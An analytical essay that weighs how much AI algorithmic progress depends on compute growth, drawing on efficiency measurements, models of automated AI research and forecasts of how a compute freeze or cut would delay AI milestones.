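Developers have to discover even the methods that work equally well at every scale, and they use most of their research compute to search for better methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open research model, are similar. These shares show that developers value experiments highly, but not how much progress would be lost with fewer of them.

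Large experiments are especially useful because small ones can mislead. According to the Epoch AI essay, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method might also do worse than its rivals in a small test but beat them in a large one, and researchers who can run only small tests would discard it.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that correcting Kaplan's advice took two years because the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Once compute is plentiful, such discoveries become hard to miss. Forethought remarks that if the Transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale.

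A freeze would therefore affect the two kinds of dependence at different speeds. The advantage of existing scale-dependent methods would stop growing immediately. Developers would still have their chips, so experiments would continue, but they would no longer grow in number or size. For their calculations, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. That record can't show how fast efficiency would rise if either researchers or compute stopped growing. Whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for the missing experiments is a separate question.

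### Reaching GPT-2's level for less

The best evidence against a strong dependence on compute comes from efforts to reach a fixed level of performance with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report, without giving a source, that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If that is right, algorithms have improved greatly at a scale that frontier models passed years ago.

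A separate comparison of costs gives a similar number. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that a model with a slightly higher score now cost about $73, a 600-fold reduction (Willison, 2026). But cost depends on hardware as well as algorithms. OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours and Karpathy used 8 for about 3 hours, so chip-hours fell about 220-fold, and the newer chips are much faster.

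Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the calculation needed. On this division, the compute required fell about 40-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausible split, not as measurements.

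The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every entry runs on eight H100 chips, so better hardware doesn't explain the gains. According to METR (2026), the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold improvement. METR cautions that gains on such a small model may not carry over to large ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which shares an author with the Gundlach study, adds that the contest misses effects that depend on scale and that some entries exploit details of the benchmark.

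The next table converts these results into yearly rates.

| Evidence | Held fixed | Measured in | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, changes after the Transformer, 2017–2023 | Compute, at 2023's level | FLOP | 1.5 times |
| Patel and Han, data and model design together, 2019–2025 | Compute, at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | FLOP | 1.6 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Loss | Training time | 2.5 times |
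| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024–2026 | Loss and hardware | Training time | 6.6 times |

The higher rates come from measuring how long a run takes, which also falls when programmers keep the chips busier. According to Byrnes, an update to a standard software library was enough to improve one speedrun record by 9%. Such gains would help a developer with a fixed stock of chips, but they are limited because a chip can't be more than fully used. The speedrun also started from a program that nobody had yet worked hard to improve.

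In the earlier example of a freeze, an efficiency gain of 1.5 times a year left progress at 16% of its former speed. A gain of 2.5 times would leave it at 37%, and a gain of 6.6 times at 76%. The two lowest rates in the table are probably the better guide to pretraining, since they measure gains from methods that developers of large models adopted. They exclude gains from reinforcement learning, which have been large since 2024.

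### Distillation

Small models that match older, larger ones seem to offer further evidence that compute matters less than it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, does substantially better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Both took about the same amount of compute to train. The Epoch AI essay uses this comparison to derive an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

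Some of these gains can come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the original training compute. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one. The reduction in compute then looks like the result of a better algorithm, although it depends on an earlier training run that used more compute.

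Nobody has measured how much of the overall trend comes from distillation. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew to be distilled and still found a gain of about sixfold a year, so distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But developers don't always disclose distillation, and many also train on text written by larger models, which has a similar effect. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year.

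Distillation would be less useful in a long freeze on compute. It reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, which would free chips for other work, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best one available. Small models could keep catching up until they neared the level of the largest. After that, they could improve only as fast as the largest models, which would have to improve without more compute.

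### Could researchers change direction?

Developers may have found scale-dependent methods because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues make this argument in an appendix, after setting out the opposite case with a simple model. The usual assumption is that capability tracks effective compute, A × T (algorithmic efficiency times training compute), so better algorithms help even if T never changes. They compare it with an extreme alternative:

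capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose T is frozen at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. If the world worked this way, even a large research advance beyond that point would not increase capability until more chips arrived.

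Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but reply that this may have been because compute was growing. A company that expects five times as much compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best with this year's amount. Companies also would have had little reason to search for methods that needed far more compute than anyone had, because nobody could have tested them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, developers would have a strong incentive to get more from runs of a fixed size, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that research shifts towards whatever has become scarce or valuable.

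The speedrun gives this argument some support, because its contestants could not add chips and still improved the result far faster than the historical rate. The small gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations don't refute the argument, since the researchers tested only components that had become standard in large models. A search aimed at small models might have found others. The experience of Chinese developers, who have had to work with fewer advanced chips, is a test closer to the frontier.

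Redirected research may not fully replace growth in compute. Academic laboratories have worked under tight limits for years, yet models trained on small budgets have fallen far behind the frontier. The Epoch AI essay raises the question of why researchers haven't already found large gains at fixed compute, if such gains are easy to find. The incentive argument partly answers this, but it applies less well to the many researchers who never expected to have more chips.

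The level at which compute froze would matter too. A developer limited to today's largest clusters could still run experiments that were impossible a few years ago. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale opens up a new set of possible improvements, which researchers then take time to explore. If so, algorithms could keep improving for some time after a freeze. Nobody knows how many such improvements there are, so a forecast based on past rates of progress could be too high or too low.

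## Whether automated research can replace compute

A developer that can't buy more chips can still expand its research by hiring people or by using AI systems, which already do part of AI research. If these systems find more efficient methods, the next model will be more capable and will do research faster. This loop doesn't require new chips, so it is the strongest reason to expect rapid progress even if compute stops growing.

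### The case for the loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, make this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March.

By one estimate, full automation would produce the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more compute to run than today's models.

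More researchers bring diminishing returns, because the easiest discoveries come first. The loop of AI improving AI can accelerate only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that each doubling of effort yields between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate from these figures that, after full automation, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months.

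The calculation leaves out limits from compute or data. Two of the three estimates have 90% intervals that extend below one, where progress would slow down instead. All three come from years when compute grew rapidly, so the returns would probably be lower if compute were fixed, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Automated research could make up for a freeze in compute with a smaller speedup in software progress than this. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace.

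### Researchers sharing a fixed cluster

Suppose ten researchers share a cluster that can run 100 experiments a week, and ten more join them. If the cluster is already full and every idea needs its own experiment, the newcomers add nothing. But they could study earlier results, drop weak ideas before testing them and stop failing runs early, so the team would learn more from the same 100 experiments.

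The elasticity of substitution measures how far labour can replace compute in this way. At zero, it can't replace compute at all. Below one, the two are complements, and a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research however many researchers there are. Above one, they are substitutes, and research can keep growing through labour alone. Economists often use this formula:

R = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = (σ − 1)/σ

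R is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The weights of one half make compute and labour equally important at the start. The table shows the factor by which research output rises as L grows and K stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
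| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the value 0.83 to present the argument for a bottleneck. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit would rule out endless acceleration, but a 30-fold speedup would still be an enormous change.

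The elasticity matters much less for doubling research output. Doubling takes about 4.5 times the labour at an elasticity of 0.83, 4 times at 1 and 3.2 times at 2.58. It becomes impossible only at an elasticity of about 0.5 or below.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

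In their first model, research depends on the total amount of experiment compute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute.

Their other model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each FLOP became cheaper. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

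The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but any change in it over time would. The assumption also means that the number of full-size experiments each company could run, one of the two inputs in the second model, never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

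The first estimate is also uncertain. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The staff numbers included people who did no research, and many of the wage figures came from job advertisements and salary websites. Above all, no company in the data had a rapidly growing research workforce and a fixed stock of chips at the same time.

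Better algorithms might ease the compute limit on research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that they have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed capability, but not if they must test each idea at the full size of the next training run, because that run still uses all the compute available to the developer. A freeze in compute would at least stop full-size experiments from growing.

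Small experiments could also replace large ones if their results reliably held at larger scales. A company that could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the full size could do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. But this is a one-off gain unless researchers, human or AI, keep getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out whether research labour can replace compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. It would be easier to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

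### When the loop sustains itself

A one-time doubling of research output would not sustain the pace of progress for long, because new ideas become harder to find. With no new chips or staff, research output can keep growing only if the AI systems doing the research keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback between better AI and more research must be for progress to accelerate by itself.

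Their condition uses an ordinary elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They ask how much faster algorithms improve when algorithms are already better. Suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and rises by 10 a month, or 10%. By the time it reaches 200, the monthly gain depends on the total elasticity:

| Total elasticity | Monthly gain at 200 | Growth rate |
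|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 7% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 28 | 14% |

The total elasticity must therefore exceed one for progress to speed up without outside help. Below one, progress continues but slows down.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed one. They put the first, the return to research, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The second is the number of points that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they estimate at 6.5. The third is how much each index point raises research productivity, and it must be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, using the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

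The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, whereas reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

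Even below the threshold, the loop can greatly reduce how much a freeze slows progress. If ideas become harder to find at about the rate Chan and colleagues use, a gain of 9% per point means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 35% longer than the one before, compared with 100% longer without help from AI.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop already exceeds it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' work for fixed compute, the threshold rises to 2.7 times the original estimate. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold.

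The estimated 9% gain could rise or fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to bring a larger gain as models take on more of the research. But the estimate comes from a period when experiment compute was growing, and the gain could shrink if researchers had to compete for a fixed cluster. Some improvements, such as keeping chips busier, can also yield only limited gains, so they could speed up progress only briefly.

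### More capable or cheaper to run

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two factors in the loop. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

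Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when research effort doubles, and both numbers must exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but the data are too poor to treat that figure as a forecast probability. Knowing how fast efficiency is actually improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

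"Compute" in this model means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out experiment and training compute, and says the model therefore can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an acceleration. This omission makes the 49% look too high for a freeze. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a cheaper way of doing the same task, which pushes the estimate down.

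### Getting more from each experiment

If AI systems choose better experiments, researchers can learn more from the same computing cluster. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight research tasks they wrote on problems such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each run, the AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. This separated research skill from programming skill. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

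Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI and the same compute. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, which is a 16-fold increase in a year. At the slow end of the interval for that doubling time, five months, the increase is still fivefold. Experiment compute has roughly tripled each year, so if the trend carried over to large-scale research, better choices of experiment could more than replace the growth in compute that a freeze would stop.

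There are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully. The models' final scores, however quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no sign of accelerating. AI has become much faster at matching an expert's result than at going beyond it, which is what a developer at the frontier needs. A multiplier of 2 also means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips.

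The tasks were also tidier than real research. Each had a quick, reliable score, whereas frontier researchers often have to work out how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scores visible.

None of the 540 AI submissions classified contained a new invention. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this may reflect the tasks more than a weakness of AI. The models were worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

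TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig et al. estimated that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out this kind of skill. With research fully automated, the loop would sustain itself if each index point increased the research labour from a unit of inference compute by about 21%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this increase at 15% to 30%. If a third of research spending still went to people, the increase would have to be in the upper half of that range, and the loop would fail once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Both results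 assume that skill on a single chip improves at the same rate as skill in frontier research.

### Automated researchers use chips too

Running the 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would take all of OpenAI's inference compute. In a freeze, every chip used this way would be unavailable for experiments, training or customers. This demand is already rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues).

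Running AI researchers for longer brings limited gains. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute and raised total cost by 53%, but the 95% interval for efficiency, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR found a similar limit when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

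Developers can also make each automated researcher cheaper to run. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), not counting hardware improvements. At that rate, the same chips could run about three times as many automated researchers each year, but they would all share an experiment cluster that had stopped growing.

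## How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

To estimate how many years a chip shortage would delay AI, forecasters need a model that links compute to algorithms, and both to capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit model for a slowdown. They conclude that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

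### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model's four quantities are the 50% time horizon (Y), training compute (C), experiment compute (E) and algorithmic efficiency (A). Effective compute is A × C. "Growth" here means the number of doublings per year. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles twice a year, so halving its growth leaves it doubling once a year.

The first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

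growth of Y = g × (growth of C + growth of A)

If effective compute rises by 1%, the horizon rises by g%. The second assumption describes how algorithms improve:

growth of A = k × Eᵘ ÷ Aᵛ

Here k is a constant, u sets how much extra experiment compute helps, and v sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better. If E grows steadily, A's growth speeds up when the top of the fraction is growing faster than the bottom and slows down when the bottom is growing faster, until it settles at u/v times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take only months while compute grows quickly. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for u/v, so each doubling of experiment compute would eventually bring 0.95 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

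The last step assumes that developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = g × (1 + u/v) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 and found that it grew steadily, as the time horizon did. From this they infer that the multiplier g × (1 + u/v) is constant. The two grew at nearly the same rate, which puts the multiplier at about 1.

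METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. If compute growth halves, the doubling time becomes 14 months, and the horizon grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Going from 8-hour tasks to month-long ones (about 160 working hours) requires 4.3 doublings, which would take 60 months instead of 30.

Steady growth in both quantities doesn't prove that one causes the other, since the number of researchers and the money invested also grew quickly over those years. The second equation leaves out research labour, so it assumes that compute causes algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a loop in which AI researchers improve software without new chips.

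In an appendix they add human researchers, giving them about two-thirds of the weight in research, and assume OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, freezing compute completely would leave progress at between a tenth and a sixth of its old speed. But if automated researchers made effective labour grow tenfold a year, progress would continue at between half and four-fifths of its old speed even with compute frozen. Labour has a small effect in the appendix mostly because only people are counted.

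### The Llama and Qwen test

If the first equation is right and g is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when both horizon and compute are plotted on logarithmic scales. The lines for different algorithms should have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

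They then fitted one slope to all the points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). An R² of 1 would mean that every group's points lay exactly on a straight line with that slope.

The lines flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text. The smaller models had far more data than is efficient for their size, so adding parameters helped a lot at first and less as the models neared the efficient ratio of data to parameters. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the compute an efficient run would have needed to reach the same loss. This adjustment raised R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as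 long.

Combining this slope with the growth of horizons and training compute across METR's sample gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 Epoch AI estimate. The 95% interval is about 2 to 37 times a year.

The test supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second, which accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect of compute, because comparing finished models can't show how fast algorithms would have improved with fewer experiments. Both families also consist of fairly weak models, and Fithian found that horizons of a few minutes are easier to lengthen by a given factor than longer ones.

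### A forecast with slower growth

To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to plan and build.

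In the forecast, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is 7 years. The tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability are shorter than those it can complete with 50% reliability, so more of the growth needed to reach one month comes after 2028, when growth is slower. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

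The result also depends on the line staying straight. Whitfill and colleagues tried a curve in which each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and it fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, the delay for one-week tasks grows from 2 years to 7. A curve with an extra adjustable number would fit at least as well even if returns didn't diminish, so the better fit is only weak evidence that they do. But two curves that fit the data about equally well can differ by five years in the delay they predict.

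### The forecast against later measurements

AI has advanced faster than the trend from which the forecast started. In January 2026, Cotra extended the old trend and got a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. By November, the best models were reportedly completing tasks about a work week (40 hours) long on the longer task set that Kinniment and colleagues introduced. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month after two more doublings, around mid-2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins later than that, so the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear.

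Spending has not yet clearly departed from the projection. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, not counting the falling price of computation. The projected slowdown has not started, so nobody can yet check the forecast against results.

But the proportional rule fits recent history badly. With a multiplier of about 1, tenfold yearly growth in time horizons should have required roughly the same growth in compute, but Anthropic's spending grew only fourfold and OpenAI's threefold. One explanation is that each unit of compute now lengthens horizons more than it used to, perhaps because of reinforcement learning. The rule could then still hold with a larger multiplier, and halving compute growth today would lengthen the doubling time of horizons from 3.6 months to 7.2 and delay AI that can do one-month tasks by about 7 months. The other explanation is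 that algorithms are improving for reasons unrelated to experiment compute, such as automated research, in which case the second equation is wrong.

The speedup may also be narrower than the time horizon suggests. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

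The measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, even the doubling time could be wrong, and that testing this would take data METR hasn't released. Errors in the horizon also shift forecast dates more when growth is slow. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast date by about 4 months when the doubling time is 3.6 months and by 17 months when it is 14 months.

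### Freezing compute

In the equation behind the proportional rule, algorithms keep improving when E is fixed, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The rule itself, taken literally, implies that progress stops when compute stops growing. If v is 1 and algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins, then over five years of frozen compute they would become about 7 times as efficient, and the horizon would lengthen about 2.5-fold. On the old trend, the horizon would have lengthened that much in nine months.

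The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model better suited to a freeze because it calculates research progress year by year and includes the work AI does. Its milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and, later, superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes as much better than the best humans at virtually everything. A forecaster at the project ran the model with colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters and stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute at different dates.

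| Growth of compute | Automated Coder | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A freeze in 2027 lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder from 3 years to 12. In the same forecaster's simplified account, about half of progress comes from added training compute, and a freeze ends that contribution at once. The other half comes from better software, which depends on research effort. The model uses an assumption, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year, and the forecaster expected that to slow to twofold by 2030. At those rates, compute adds roughly 30% to 55% to research effort each year, whereas growth in human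 labour adds 10% to 20%.

Compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stopped growing, software progress would eventually fall to around 30% of its normal speed. The fall would take years, because experiments would continue but stop growing. Over the first 12 years, software progress would average about half its normal speed. Since software normally provides only half of AI progress and compute growth provides the rest, AI progress overall would average about a quarter of its old pace.

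A freeze in 2029 would delay the Automated Coder much less, by about a year, because the milestone would then be only 1.2 years away. Developers would have two more years' growth in chips, and the freeze would have little time to slow their software progress before they reached the milestone. The next stage would still take three times as long as it would with growing compute.

The simplified account leaves out automation. In the full model, AI labour makes up for some of the missing compute, but more coding labour can never raise research effort by more than 15 times. The full model leaves out AI that designs better chips, so it probably understates how much faster progress would be if compute kept growing.

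The baseline for these runs is now out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the project's forecasts much earlier. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

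Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

If the new forecasts are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would resemble the 2029 row of the table more than the 2027 row, with most of the delay coming after AI had taken over research. But the model misjudged the effect of automation so badly that it may also have the wrong value for the effect of compute, so the delays it predicts are less reliable than their exact dates suggest.

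### A tenfold cut

A 2026 analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how much progress would slow if a developer lost 90% of its R&D compute and added no more chips. In the median case, progress would be about 6 times slower than if the developer kept all its existing chips but added no more, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The modification was needed because the usual formula for effective compute handles a sudden cut badly. That formula multiplies all the training compute a developer has used so far by the efficiency of its current algorithms. Dividing the first number by ten would make capability collapse overnight, although the company would still have its best model. Leaving the number alone is also wrong, because each new algorithm would then improve the value of training runs that ended years ago. In reality a developer has to spend compute on new training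 to benefit from a new algorithm. The modified model therefore applies current efficiency only to current training:

growth rate of K = T × S ÷ K

K is capability, measured as the effective compute built up so far. T is the training compute used per year, and S is software efficiency. When T falls to a tenth of its previous level, progress at first slows tenfold. S then grows faster than K, so progress partly recovers. The rate of progress settles when S and K grow at the same rate.

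The lasting slowdown, N, follows from comparing the two developers at the same level of capability. The one that suffered the cut progresses 1/N as fast and has a tenth of the training compute, so its software must be 10/N times as efficient as the other's. Better software also makes further ideas harder to find. The model captures this by dividing research effort by Sᵇ, where b measures how fast ideas get harder. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor f, software improves f × (10/N)ᵇ times more slowly. In the long run that must equal N, since software and capability grow at the same rate:

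N = f × (10/N)ᵇ, or N = (f × 10ᵇ)^(1/(1 + b))

If f = 2.5, the survey-based figure for a tenfold change in experiment compute, and b = 1, then N is the square root of 25, which is 5. At any given capability, the developer with fewer chips needs software twice as good. Its research effort is 2.5 times lower and its next ideas are twice as hard to find, so it progresses 5 times more slowly.

If ideas hardly get harder to find (b near 0), the slowdown is f. If they get harder extremely fast, software can't compensate and the slowdown is the full 10.

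The value of f should rise once AI does the research, because a cut in compute then means fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. One informal estimate is that a fivefold cut slows algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 while people do most of the research, and by a factor of 3.5 once AI does all of it. Extending the second figure to a tenfold cut gives an f of about 6.

| Fall in research effort (f) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
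|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

In the full simulations, the slowdown was about fivefold for a cut two years before the Automated Coder, and it changed little when the cut came at other capability levels. Most of the uncertainty came from the current rate of software progress, which is also where earlier estimates differ most.

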